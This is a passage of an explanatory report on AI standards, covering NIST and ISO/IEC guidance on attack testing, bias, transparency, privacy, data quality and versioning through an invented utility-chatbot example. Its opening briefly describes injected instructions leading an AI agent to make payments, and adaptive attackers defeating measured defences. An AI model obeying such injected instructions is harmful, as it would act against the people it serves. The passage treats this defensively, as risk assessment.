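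The company faces a greater risk if it replaces the chatbot with an agent, a system that can take actions such as booking repairs or issuing refunds, because an injected instruction might then cause a payment as well as a bad answer. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft new edition of the taxonomy, SP 2400-102, which concentrates on attacks on agents and adds a separate index for them. NIST is taking comments until 18 December, so the 2025 edition remains the latest final version. Like that edition, the draft is meant to inform other standards and later practice guides.

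A tester can measure resistance to an attack by the share of attempts that succeed. If 500 attempts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of similar attempts would work. That limit may not hold for real attackers, who change their methods after each failure and may find a new technique that succeeds almost every time. A low attack success rate in last year's test is therefore weaker evidence of current performance than a low error rate in last year's test in fog, because fog doesn't change in response to the system's defenses.

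### Adapting the SP 800-53 controls

NIST's SP 800-53 is closer to a checklist. It is a general catalogue of security and privacy controls, which US federal agencies apply to their own information systems. One control limits users and programs to the access they need for their tasks, and another limits the number of failed logins. An assessor can check whether an organisation has put each control in place, but many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how many failed logins to allow.

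The catalogue predates most current AI, so its users need help in applying it to things like model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. NIST is writing "overlays", which select and adapt controls for a particular kind of system. In October 2026, it renamed the project to follow the executive order on "super intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the overlays will cover five uses:

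- adapting and using a generative system, such as an assistant;
- using and fine-tuning a predictive system;
- using a single agent;
- using several agents together;
- developing AI systems.

The project is still at an early stage. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI in January 2026. In the outline, NIST (2026) asked for comments on the structure, the level of detail and the choice of controls. The project page listed no finished overlay when NIST last updated it on 20 October. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes a mapping between the controls and other NIST guidance that NIST may produce for developers, "resources pending".

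Until the overlays exist, the electricity company has to adapt the controls itself. For an agent that books repairs, its security staff might interpret the control on access to mean that the agent can see addresses but not bank details. Another company might let its agent see both and still say that it applies SP 800-53. An assessor would mostly check that the controls are present and operating, so a customer would still want to know how the agent responds to a real attack.

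### Bias and its sources

ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, defines bias broadly as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others. This definition includes differences that nobody would want to correct, such as when a hiring tool ranks qualified welders above other applicants for a welding job. The title of a later specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024), therefore refers to "unwanted bias".

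NIST's main document on the subject, Special Publication 1270 of 2022, groups biases by the same three sources as the AI RMF. In the case of a tool that ranks job applicants, they might look like this:

- Systemic bias comes from the practices of institutions. If a company recruited for decades from two nearby colleges, its records will favour people who went there, even if no manager disliked anyone else.
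- Statistical and computational bias comes from data or algorithms, for instance when the training records contain too few women for the model to learn what predicts their success.
- Human bias comes from how people think. A recruiter who sees a low score first may read the rest of the application less generously.

A developer who tests only the model can miss systemic and human bias. Better data may reduce statistical bias, but it won't stop a recruiter from trusting an applicant's score too much. NIST therefore recommends examining the people and institutions around a system as well as its code.

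None of these documents sets an acceptable level of bias, and neither does the AI RMF. TR 24027 describes several ways to measure bias, and TS 12791 describes ways to treat unwanted bias at different stages of a system's life. For a numerical threshold, US employers have usually used the four-fifths rule in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted the guidelines with three other agencies. They apply to any selection procedure, whether a typing test or an AI model. Under the rule, the EEOC (1978) generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

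In a hypothetical example, an employer's AI tool selects 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group (30%) and 42 of 200 from another (21%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.70, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. To reach the threshold, the employer would have had to select 48 people from the smaller group, six more than it did.

A statistician would also ask whether luck could explain the gap. The overall selection rate is 342 out of 1,200, or 28.5%. If both groups really had the same chance, the standard error of the difference would be

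√(0.285 × 0.715 × (1/1,000 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.035.

The gap of 0.09 is about 2.6 times as large, so the *z*-score is about 2.6. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about once in a hundred such rounds of hiring.

The ratio and the *z*-score can disagree. If the employer selects 30 of 100 applicants from one group and 4 of 20 from the other, the ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold, but the *z*-score is only about 0.9. With 3,000 of 10,000 and 500 of 2,000, the ratio is 0.83, above the threshold, but the *z*-score is about 4.5. Under the guidelines, a large difference may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, and a small one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

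So four-fifths is a threshold for further scrutiny, and an employer whose tool falls below it can still justify the tool with a validity study, such as one showing that scores predict important parts of job performance. The employer should also look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact. The EEOC warned that evidence good enough to justify a pass/fail test may not justify using the same test to rank people. This is especially relevant to AI because many AI tools rank people.

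The guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group but not age or disability. Also, if the hiring process as a whole shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually don't expect the employer to examine each part, so later interviews could hide the effect of a biased AI screen.

### The rule's legal standing in December 2026

The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (May 2023) discussed how existing rules apply to AI tools. Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment. According to *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by the law firm Seyfarth, the agency has since removed the document from its website. Seyfarth connects the removal with an executive order against disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages a group even if it did not intend to discriminate.

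The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear a lawsuit will start making decisions by race. It cites New Haven, which discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this broke the law, because the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

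The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It would presume that a selection procedure is job-related, and the employer would need only a rational business purpose. Applicants would have to show that the particular practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. In the invented example, a ratio of 0.70 would no longer require the employer to produce a validity study.

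Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires, and that an AI system can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. This is a serious problem for the Justice Department's presumption. It's easy to see why a typing test might be relevant to a typist's job, but an AI tool may give weight to details that no person chose, and without a validity study nobody may know whether those details relate to the work. The New Haven case is a problem for the older approach, because it shows that an employer who finds a bad ratio can't safely correct it by changing the results according to race.

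The opinion doesn't have the force of law, and employers can still face liability, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and neither the Justice Department nor the EEOC can repeal it. The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reported in July that the EEOC planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, and to propose ending the record-keeping rules separately. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* later reported that the White House was reviewing the rescission. The EEOC appears not to have issued a final rule by early December.

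The Office of Personnel Management has already removed references to the guidelines from the federal government's own hiring regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026). According to the National Law Review, rescission would leave private employers open to lawsuits from applicants and state agencies while removing the accepted method of defending a hiring procedure. Courts might still use that method. The employer with a ratio of 0.70 is therefore less likely to hear from the EEOC than it was in 2023, but a rejected applicant could still use that figure in a lawsuit.

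### Why fairness measures conflict

The four-fifths rule compares selection rates between groups. An employer could instead ask whether the people it selects from each group are equally likely to do the job well, or whether able applicants in each group have the same chance of selection. All three tests sound reasonable, but a tool can satisfy two and fail the third.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the employer in the example knows which applicants would do the job well.

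| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 200 |
| Able to do the job well | 500 (50%) | 70 (35%) |
| Selected | 300 (30%) | 42 (21%) |
| Selected and able | 250 | 35 |
| Share of selected applicants who are able | 83% | 83% |
| Share of able applicants selected | 50% | 50% |
| Share of other applicants selected | 10% | 5% |

An able applicant has an even chance in both groups, and a selected applicant is equally likely to be able in both. But the ratio of selection rates is still 0.70. The reason is that there are two ways to work out the proportion of a group that is both selected and able, and they must agree:

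selection rate × share of selected who are able = share of applicants who are able × share of able who are selected.

Both sides come to 25% for the larger group and 17.5% for the smaller group. If the two groups have the same share of selected applicants who are able, and the same share of able applicants who are selected, their selection rates must differ by the same ratio as their proportions of able applicants. Here that ratio is 35 to 50, or 0.70.

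The employer could equalise the selection rates by selecting 18 more people from the smaller group. If 15 of them could do the job, the share of selected people who could do it would stay at 83%, but the tool would then select 71% of the able applicants in the smaller group and only 50% in the larger one. If none of them could do the job, the tool would still select 50% of the able applicants in each group, but only 58% of the people selected from the smaller group would be able to do the job.

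The last row of the table shows another conflict. Applicants who can't do the job well are about twice as likely to be selected if they belong to the larger group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that when groups differ in the proportion of able people, an imperfect tool whose selections are equally reliable for both groups can't also have equal rates of both kinds of error.

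All of this depends on who counts as able. The 50% and 35% might come from managers' ratings of past employees, which can contain the systemic and human bias that NIST describes. If the managers' standards had led the employer to overlook 30 able people among the smaller group's rejected applicants, half of that group would be able too, and the tool would have found only 35% of them. People will tend to consider the tool fair if they trust the ratings and think it repeats old mistakes if they don't. TR 24027 describes the measures but can't resolve that disagreement.

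Once an employer has chosen a fairness measure, it can rebalance the training data, add a constraint during training or adjust the cut-off scores for each group afterwards. The last technique is often the simplest, but in the United States, Title VII has prohibited employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes since 1991.

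## What standards require on transparency, privacy, data quality and versioning

A company that buys an AI system can rarely repeat all of the developer's tests, so it relies on the developer's disclosures and treatment of personal data, the quality of the training data, and the system still being the version tested. ISO/IEC, IEEE and NIST cover these subjects in separate documents, which define many terms and list many records to keep but set few pass-or-fail thresholds. NIST comes closest to a numerical limit in its guidance on differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a published result reveals about any one person.

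### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

In the AI RMF, transparency concerns what happened in a system, explainability concerns how the system reached a decision, and interpretability concerns why it did so and what the result means for the user.

Suppose an employer's AI tool rejects a welder's application. The employer is transparent if it tells the welder that a tool scored the application 41 out of 100 and rejects any application below 50. An explanation might show that the tool took off 15 points for a two-year gap between jobs. To interpret the score, the welder also needs to know what it represents, perhaps how likely a person is to stay in the job for a year. The employer could disclose the score and the cut-off even if nobody, including the developer, knew how the tool arrived at 41.

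The AI RMF has two subcategories on transparency. Under MEASURE 2.8, an organisation examines and documents risks to transparency and accountability. Under MEASURE 2.9, it explains, validates and documents the model and interprets the output in context. NIST doesn't specify how much the organisation must tell outsiders.

ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), is the main source for a list of what an organisation could disclose. It sorts the information into four levels. The context level covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices. The system level covers matters such as intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses and logging. The model level covers how the model was built, its dependence on other models and its computing costs. The dataset level covers where the data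 came from, their biases and limitations, and how they are maintained.

ISO/IEC 12792 is a vocabulary, so the only record is the disclosure itself, and the standard sets no minimum amount of disclosure. Two developers who use the taxonomy will mean the same thing by "functional limitations", which makes their disclosures easier to compare, but one may list thirty limitations and the other two. Ivan Serwano of the British standards body BSI described the draft as a starting point for more specific standards. He also pointed out in *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792* that the draft covered a system's effects on society but not society's effects on how well the system performs.

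IEEE 7001 grades an autonomous system's transparency from 0 (none) to 5, with separate scales for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. On the scale for users, a system with clear written information about its behaviour can reach level 1, and one with interactive training material can reach level 2. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something. At level 4, the user can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to the user's needs.

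If the electricity company buys an autonomous drone, an engineer can test whether pressing its "why" button produces an explanation. IEEE lets whoever specifies the drone decide which level of transparency is enough for each group. The levels describe the kind of explanation more than its accuracy, so the engineer should also compare the drone's answers with its flight log.

### What a deployer should receive from a developer

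For a chatbot that runs on a supplier's model, the electricity company would need at least the information below, which is based mostly on the entries in ISO/IEC 12792.

| Information from the developer | What the electricity company can do with it |
|---|---|
| Intended and precluded uses | Check whether the developer expected questions from the public about electrical danger |
| Known limitations | Write test questions about the weak points, such as long messages or particular languages |
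| Exact version of the model and its filters | Confirm that the test results apply to the product on sale |
| Test results, with the test data and conditions | Judge how far the tests resemble its own customers' questions |
| Origin, dates and known gaps of the training data | Look for missing groups, outdated facts and personal data |
| What the supplier logs, and for how long | Tell customers who can read their chats |
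| Other models and suppliers involved | Find out who else could change the system |
| Notice of updates, retirement dates and a contact for incidents | Plan new tests and know whom to call |

A developer has reasons to withhold some of this information. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft from July, notes that details of a training dataset can help a buyer but expose the people in it, and that information useful to customers can also help attackers. Long documents are also harder to read and keep up to date. The draft suggests separate versions for different audiences, though this means more work for the developer. The electricity company could also ask for some details under a confidentiality agreement.

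The draft contains templates that a reader can check a document against. The dataset template has seven main fields, but only one is compulsory. That field must identify the dataset well enough for a reader to tell whether a given dataset is the one described. Fields on composition and provenance, and on governance, are recommended, while those on intended use, usage rights, evaluation and maintenance are optional. A developer could therefore conform to the basic template without publishing any evidence that the data are good. If the developer includes such evidence, it must go in the matching field, where buyers can find it.

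Amironesei and Dunietz kept the template loose because it has to suit every sector and kind of dataset. They put more detailed requirements in a default profile, which an organisation can modify or replace. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit the final text to the US committee that works with SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. SC 42 may then adopt, change or reject it.

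The draft also does not cover whole AI systems. It defines a model as only its architecture and parameters, which excludes a separate filter that checks the model's answers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, had asked NIST for clearer guidance on systems in comments on an earlier outline, according to CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. Amironesei and Dunietz reply that documentation practices for systems are less mature and that a standard would have little literature to build on.

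That may be a fair reason not to write requirements yet, but it leaves out much of what the electricity company needs. Its chatbot is safe largely because a filter catches messages about hazards, and a complete document about the underlying model wouldn't cover that filter. ISO/IEC 12792 at least provides terms for describing a system, which the company would have to turn into requirements in its contract.

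### Privacy and inferred facts

NIST (2026) released the final version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework on 8 December 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies to any technology. In the draft, NIST (2025) described privacy as a broad concept that helps safeguard values such as autonomy and dignity. Privacy risk concerns problems, such as embarrassment, discrimination or financial loss, that people could experience when an organisation collects, uses, shares or deletes data.

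Privacy problems can occur without a hacker or a leak. NIST gives the example of smart electricity meters, which record a household's use in enough detail to show what people do at home. Residents may feel watched even when the meters work as intended.

AI makes it possible to learn more from such records. *NIST updates privacy guidance on how AI can infer sensitive details* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the final framework's new material on AI covers the risk that a model might infer sensitive details about a person. Suppose the electricity company trains a model on meter readings to forecast demand. A small, steady load every night might come from a machine that helps someone breathe. The customer never told the company about an illness, so deleting a "medical condition" field wouldn't solve the problem. If the inference is wrong, the customer may be unable to correct it because they don't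 know the company made it.

NIST groups the work into five functions. The organisation identifies its data and the risks, governs them through policies and responsibilities, controls how it processes data, communicates with the people concerned, and protects the data against security breaches. For AI, Pogorelec lists steps that include assigning responsibility for privacy, reviewing policies as the system changes, and deciding how much personal data the model needs. The electricity company might find that it can forecast demand from readings for whole streets, so it would not need to keep each household's night-time readings for this purpose.

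The resulting records are a risk assessment, which covers the likelihood and impact of each problem, and Current and Target Profiles like those in the AI RMF. The framework also has tiers, which describe how well an organisation's processes and resources match its privacy risks. None of these sets a limit on acceptable risk. In the draft, NIST allowed an organisation to accept a risk if it judged the problems minor or unlikely. NIST also counted privacy notices and consent forms as ways of sharing risk with individuals, so a customer who clicks "accept" may take on part of a risk that the company understands much better.

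The AI RMF adds little to this. Under MEASURE 2.10, an organisation examines and documents a system's privacy risk.

### Differential privacy and epsilon

Removing names from a dataset often fails to hide the people in it. NIST's 2023 draft guidelines on differential privacy describe how Latanya Sweeney used public voter records in 1997 to identify the Massachusetts governor, William Weld, in a medical database without names. She matched sex, ZIP code and date of birth, a combination she found was unique for 87% of the US population.

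Differential privacy takes another approach. The analyst adds random noise to a result, so that nobody can tell much from it about whether any particular person's data went into the calculation. An analysis *M* satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of outcomes *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*].

The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's data can change the probability of an outcome, so a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0, the person's data could make no difference, and the result would be useless for learning about anyone.

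Suppose an outcome, such as a published figure that leads an insurer to reject a customer, has a 10% chance if the customer's data are not in the dataset. The table shows how much that chance could increase if the data are included.

| Releases from the same data | Total ε | Largest factor, e^ε | A 10% chance could become at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at ε = 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11% |
| One at ε = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 16% |
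| One at ε = 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Ten at ε = 0.5 each | 5 | 148 | 99.4% |

In the last row, the ten values of ε add up to 5. Each release allows a factor of only 1.65, but the factors multiply to about 148 over ten releases. Multiplying the 10% chance of rejection by 148 would give a probability above 100%, so the limit comes from the chance that the insurer does not reject the customer. That chance was 90%, and it can fall by a factor of at most 148, to 0.6%.

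These figures are all worst cases, and the actual loss of privacy may be much smaller. But a company that knows only that its total ε is 5 can't promise its customers much, so it needs to keep a running total of ε across all analyses of the same data, which NIST calls a privacy budget.

Privacy also reduces accuracy. For a simple count, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, and the error stays within about 3/ε in 95% of cases. If the electricity company published how many homes have medical equipment, the figure would usually be within 3 of the true one at ε = 1, and within 30 at ε = 0.1. An error of 30 hardly matters for a city with 12,000 such homes, but it makes the figure useless for a district with 12.

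A claim such as "our ε is 1" is incomplete without the unit of privacy, meaning what may differ between the two datasets. A meter that records every half hour produces 17,520 readings a year. A guarantee that covers only one reading may hide whether someone boiled a kettle at 7.30 one morning, but it protects the household's daily routine far less. The electricity company should ask a supplier for a guarantee that covers all of a household's data.

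Some variants of the definition have a second parameter, δ (delta), which allows the guarantee to fail completely in rare cases. A program that picks one person out of *n* and publishes that person's record can satisfy this definition if δ is greater than 1/*n*. A supplier with a million customers should therefore set δ far below one in a million. NIST advises against building methods on such variants where possible and prefers variants that avoid this problem. The preferred variants also give lower totals for privacy loss when someone analyses the same data many times, as when a developer adds noise at each step of training a model.

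NIST's draft reported a consensus that an ε of 1 or less is a conservative choice that gives strong protection in most cases. Many organisations have used values between 1 and 20, and experiments have shown that values near the top of that range don't always protect people. NIST described how to set ε as an open research question. The final version, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), appeared in March 2025 as SP 800-226 and is meant to help organisations judge claims of differential privacy. Gary Howarth of NIST, a co-author, said on its release that there is "no simple answer" to balancing privacy with usefulness, according to NIST.

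Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025) take up a 2019 proposal for a public registry in which organisations would record the ε they chose and other details. This might help the electricity company, which could compare its ε with those of other utilities, but the values that utilities commonly choose could still be too high.

Differential privacy also doesn't prevent the kind of inference in the meter example. NIST illustrates this with a made-up finding that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes, which anyone can apply to a particular Joe even if his data were never in the study. Similarly, a model could learn from other households what a breathing machine's load looks like and then recognise it in a new customer's readings. To prevent that, the company would have to limit what it runs the model on or how it uses the results. Differential privacy doesn't protect the original readings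 if someone steals them, either.

### Data quality

A company can protect privacy by training on synthetic data, which a program generates to resemble real records. NIST's draft Privacy Framework warns that this process may distort the patterns in the data and introduce new biases, so the company needs a way to check whether the data are still good enough.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series, which began to appear in 2024, covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. ISO/IEC treat quality as the extent to which data meet an organisation's requirements in a particular context, so the same records may be good enough for a map and too poor for training a model. The second part of the series defines characteristics and ways to measure them. Four of the most useful are:

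- accuracy, the share of recorded values that match the true ones;
- completeness, the share of expected values that are present;
- representativeness, how closely the make-up of the data matches the population on which the system will operate;
- currency, which ISO/IEC call "currentness", the extent to which the data are of the right age for their use.

The third part sets requirements for managing data quality. An organisation must state what it needs from the data, plan how to meet those needs, measure the result and correct problems, from the time it first specifies the data until it retires them. The fourth part covers processes such as labelling. The AI RMF is less specific. Under MAP 2.3, an organisation documents how it considered matters such as the availability, representativeness and suitability of data.

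Suppose the electricity company wants to train a model to predict which insulators will crack. It takes eight of its records (invented for this example) and sends an engineer to inspect the insulators again.

| Insulator | Location | Year installed | Recorded condition | Last routine inspection | Engineer's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inland | 2009 | Sound | 2025 | Sound |
| 2 | Inland | 2014 | Sound | 2026 | Sound |
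| 3 | Inland | missing | Cracked | 2024 | Cracked |
| 4 | Inland | 2011 | Sound | 2026 | Sound |
| 5 | Inland | 2018 | Sound | 2021 | Cracked |
| 6 | Inland | missing | Sound | 2025 | Sound |
| 7 | Coast | 2006 | Cracked | 2026 | Cracked |
| 8 | Coast | 2012 | missing | 2019 | Sound |

The eight records each have four fields (location, year, condition and inspection date), so there should be 32 values. Three are missing, so completeness by value is 29/32, or 91%. Only five records have all four values, so completeness by record is 63%. Completeness for the installation year alone is 75%. All three figures are correct. A supplier who wants to impress a buyer will quote 91%, but a developer whose method discards incomplete records will lose three of the eight.

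The company measures accuracy by comparing the recorded condition with the engineer's finding. Seven records have a condition, and six of them are right, so accuracy is 86%. The one error is a cracked insulator recorded as sound. Since the engineer found only three cracked insulators, the records miss a third of the cases that matter most for training the model.

The company can't calculate representativeness from the table alone. A quarter of the insulators in the table are on the coast, which would be fine if a quarter of all insulators in the network were too. If the true share is 60%, the model will have too few examples of how salt air affects insulators, and its average score on similar data won't show the problem. In data about people, the same kind of gap is one source of the bias that ISO/IEC and NIST describe.

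Currency depends on a time limit. If the company requires an inspection since the start of 2024, six of the eight records pass. One of the other two is for insulator 5, which may have cracked after its last inspection in 2021, so the record could have been accurate when someone made it.

The ISO/IEC standards give the company ways to calculate these figures but set no general threshold for the data to meet. The company has to set its own targets, ideally before it sees the results. It might require 95% accuracy for cracked insulators and, if tests show that installation year adds little to the predictions, allow a quarter of those years to be missing. It would also need a much larger sample, because one more error among seven records would lower accuracy from 86% to 71%.

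### Versioning and the limits of a test result

A version is an identifiable state of something that can change, such as a model, dataset or set of instructions. Change management means deciding who may alter it, what they must check first and how to undo the change. Four documents cover versioning and change management in different ways.

ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, requires an organisation to control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones, and repeat its AI risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes occur. ISO/IEC 5338, from 2023, describes the processes in an AI system's life cycle, including continuous validation, in which an organisation keeps checking after launch that a model performs well enough.

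NIST SP 800-218A, from 2024, applies secure software development to generative AI and powerful general-purpose models. NIST recommends that developers protect model weights, training data and configuration settings against unauthorised changes, and archive what they need for each release. MANAGE 4.1 in the AI RMF covers plans for monitoring a system after deployment, including incident response, recovery and change management.

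These documents call for records that include version histories, approvals and monitoring results. None of the four gives a general figure for how large a change must be to require retesting. ISO/IEC 42001 uses the word "significant" and leaves the organisation to decide what qualifies.

A test result for an AI system applies only to the combination of parts that was tested. When a customer writes to a company's chatbot, the model receives the question together with the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any documents the chatbot has looked up. The model's weights turn this text into a probability for each possible next word, and settings such as "temperature" determine how often the program picks a less likely word. A filter may then block the finished answer. Changing the model, prompt, documents or settings can change which answers are likely, and changing the filter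 affects which answers reach the customer.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Two model versions, three prompts, two document collections and two temperature settings make 24. A test of one combination gives only indirect evidence about the other 23. That evidence may be good if another combination differs only by a corrected spelling mistake in a document about meter colours, and poor if it uses a new model.

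### When a supplier updates a hosted model

In this invented case, the electricity company's chatbot and its hazard filter both use a model that runs on the supplier's computers. In March, after adding Spanish questions to its tests, the company asks the chatbot 3,000 questions about hazards and gets no unsafe answers. Its limit is still one unsafe answer per 1,000 such questions.

On 14 April the supplier replaces the model. The new version has the same general name, so nothing changes in the company's software. According to the supplier's release notes, the new model scores higher on general benchmarks and refuses fewer harmless requests. The following week, an employee reading a sample of chats finds one in which a customer complained about a late refund and mentioned a wire hanging over the gate. The chatbot answered only the refund complaint.

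The new model may be the cause, but on 15 April the company's web team had also rewritten the outage page that the chatbot searches for answers. The contract requires the supplier to keep each old model version available for 90 days, so the testers can put the same 3,000 questions to all four combinations of model and page.

| | Old outage page | New outage page |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 0 unsafe replies | 0 unsafe replies |
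| April model | 11 unsafe replies | 12 unsafe replies |

The April model is clearly responsible, because all 12 failures came from it. If the two models were equally safe, each failure would have been equally likely to come from either, and the chance of this result would be one in 4,096. With the new page, the April model gives four unsafe replies per 1,000 questions, four times the limit. The company expects about 1,000 hazard questions a year, so it could expect about four dangerous answers a year.

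The supplier's release notes may be accurate. A model that refuses fewer harmless requests may also be less likely to treat a passing remark about a wire as an emergency, and a general benchmark probably contains few refund complaints that also mention a hazard. The company switches back to the March model the same day. Its engineers then rewrite the filter's instructions for the April model and run the whole test again, because neither earlier result applies to the new instructions.

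Without the old version, the testers couldn't have filled in the first row of the table. They would have known that the chatbot had become unsafe but not whether to blame the supplier or the web team, and they would have had no earlier model to return to.

For each release of the chatbot, the company therefore needs to record:

- the exact version of every model, with its date, since a general name can refer to different models in March and April;
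- the system prompt and the filter's instructions;
- the documents and data sources that the chatbot can search, with a dated copy;
- the temperature and other settings, and any tools that the chatbot can use;
- the test questions, the scoring rules and the results;
- who approved the release, and which earlier version the company can restore.

The company should also decide in advance what triggers a new test. A sensible list would include:

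- a new model version, or a supplier's notice that it has changed a model or its safeguards;
- a change to the prompt, the filter, the settings or the tools;
- a change to any document about hazards;
- a new language, group of customers or purpose;
- a confirmed unsafe answer, or an unusual shift in the monitoring figures;
- a fixed period, such as three months, without a full test.

Running all 3,000 questions after every small edit would be expensive and might discourage staff from making useful corrections. The company could use 300 questions for a change to a page about tariffs and keep the full set for a new model or filter. A 300-question test would have about a 70% chance of catching a problem as common as the one in April, so the company would risk missing one.

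Some suppliers may change a model without telling their customers. To detect this, the company could ask the chatbot 100 randomly chosen hazard questions each day. If the chatbot answered four in every 1,000 questions unsafely, the company would have about a 33% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer on the first day and about a 94% chance within a week.

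## Comparisons of the texts and the gaps they find

A company that has organised its records around the AI RMF may have a customer who wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The usual way to see how much of its work counts towards both is a crosswalk, a table that matches the provisions of one framework to those of another. Researchers also compare frameworks to find what they leave out. Both kinds of comparison rely on the texts alone, so they can show what a framework recommends or requires, but not how well any AI system works.

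### How experts make a crosswalk

Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, explain NIST's method for mapping documents to each other. They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but the method doesn't depend on the subject. An expert first writes down who will use the crosswalk and why, then chooses how fine the comparison will be and what kind of relationship to record, and finally compares the provisions pair by pair.

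The simplest crosswalk records only that two provisions are related. The user has to read both documents to find out whether the provisions are equivalent, one is a prerequisite for the other, or they share a single idea. A more detailed mapping can show that one provision contains everything in the other and more, or that the two partly overlap. It also gives the basis for the match, which can be similar wording, meaning or results in practice.

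Two provisions that match in one respect may differ in another. "Test the system for bias" and "evaluate fairness" share no important words but mean nearly the same thing. Yet one company might meet the first with 50 test cases, and another might meet the second with 5,000. Even when an expert matches two provisions by their results, the expert is predicting those results, because nobody runs a system to make a crosswalk.

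NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists crosswalks between the AI RMF and texts from ISO/IEC, Singapore, Japan and South Korea, among others. Outside organisations supplied many of the crosswalks. NIST checks that each one reflects the AI RMF accurately, but warns that a listing does not imply endorsement or mean that one text fully covers the other.

The crosswalks vary in detail. One that NIST lists for ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, matches whole functions such as Govern to groups of clauses. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, on a standard for assessing an AI system's impact, goes down to categories. Microsoft's crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42001, which NIST also hosts, lists at least one match for each of the 72 subcategories. This doesn't establish full coverage, because Microsoft recorded only that the provisions are related, not how closely. MAP 1.5, on risk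 tolerance, has a single match, to an introductory clause on risk planning.

### The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure as ISO's standards for information security and quality management, so a company already certified to one of those has many of the processes it needs. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the requirements, which follow a cycle of planning the work, carrying it out, checking the results and correcting problems. Annex A lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organisation writes a Statement of Applicability, which records the controls it has chosen and its reasons for leaving out any others.

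The comparison below draws mainly on *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which tries to reconcile the two texts with the EU's AI Act.

| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps an organisation manage the risks of AI systems | Sets requirements for the policies, roles and processes with which an organisation manages AI |
| Records | The user decides which outcomes to pursue and document | Include an AI policy, risk and impact assessments, a Statement of Applicability, internal audits and management reviews |
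| Certificate | None | Optional, and typically valid for three years |
| Outside audit | Not required | Required for a certificate, with a surveillance audit each year |
| Acceptable risk | The organisation decides, within the law | The organisation decides, within the law and its contracts |

An auditor who visited the electricity company would find much of what ISO/IEC 42001 requires in the company's existing files, including the context record, the test reports and the launch decision, but might object that nobody had audited the process internally. The auditor would not have to ask the chatbot any questions, so a company with a much looser limit on unsafe answers could probably get a certificate too. A customer would still learn from the certificate that an outsider had looked at the records and found that staff were using the process, which a company's own claim to follow the AI RMF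 does not show.

### One provision in three texts

All three texts cover incidents, so a crosswalk will show a match, but the duties differ.

The AI RMF's main provision on incidents is MANAGE 4.3, which says that "Incidents and errors are communicated to relevant AI actors, including affected communities". It also calls for organisations to follow and document a process for tracking, responding to and recovering from incidents. NIST gives no deadline for communicating an incident and doesn't define how serious one must be to qualify.

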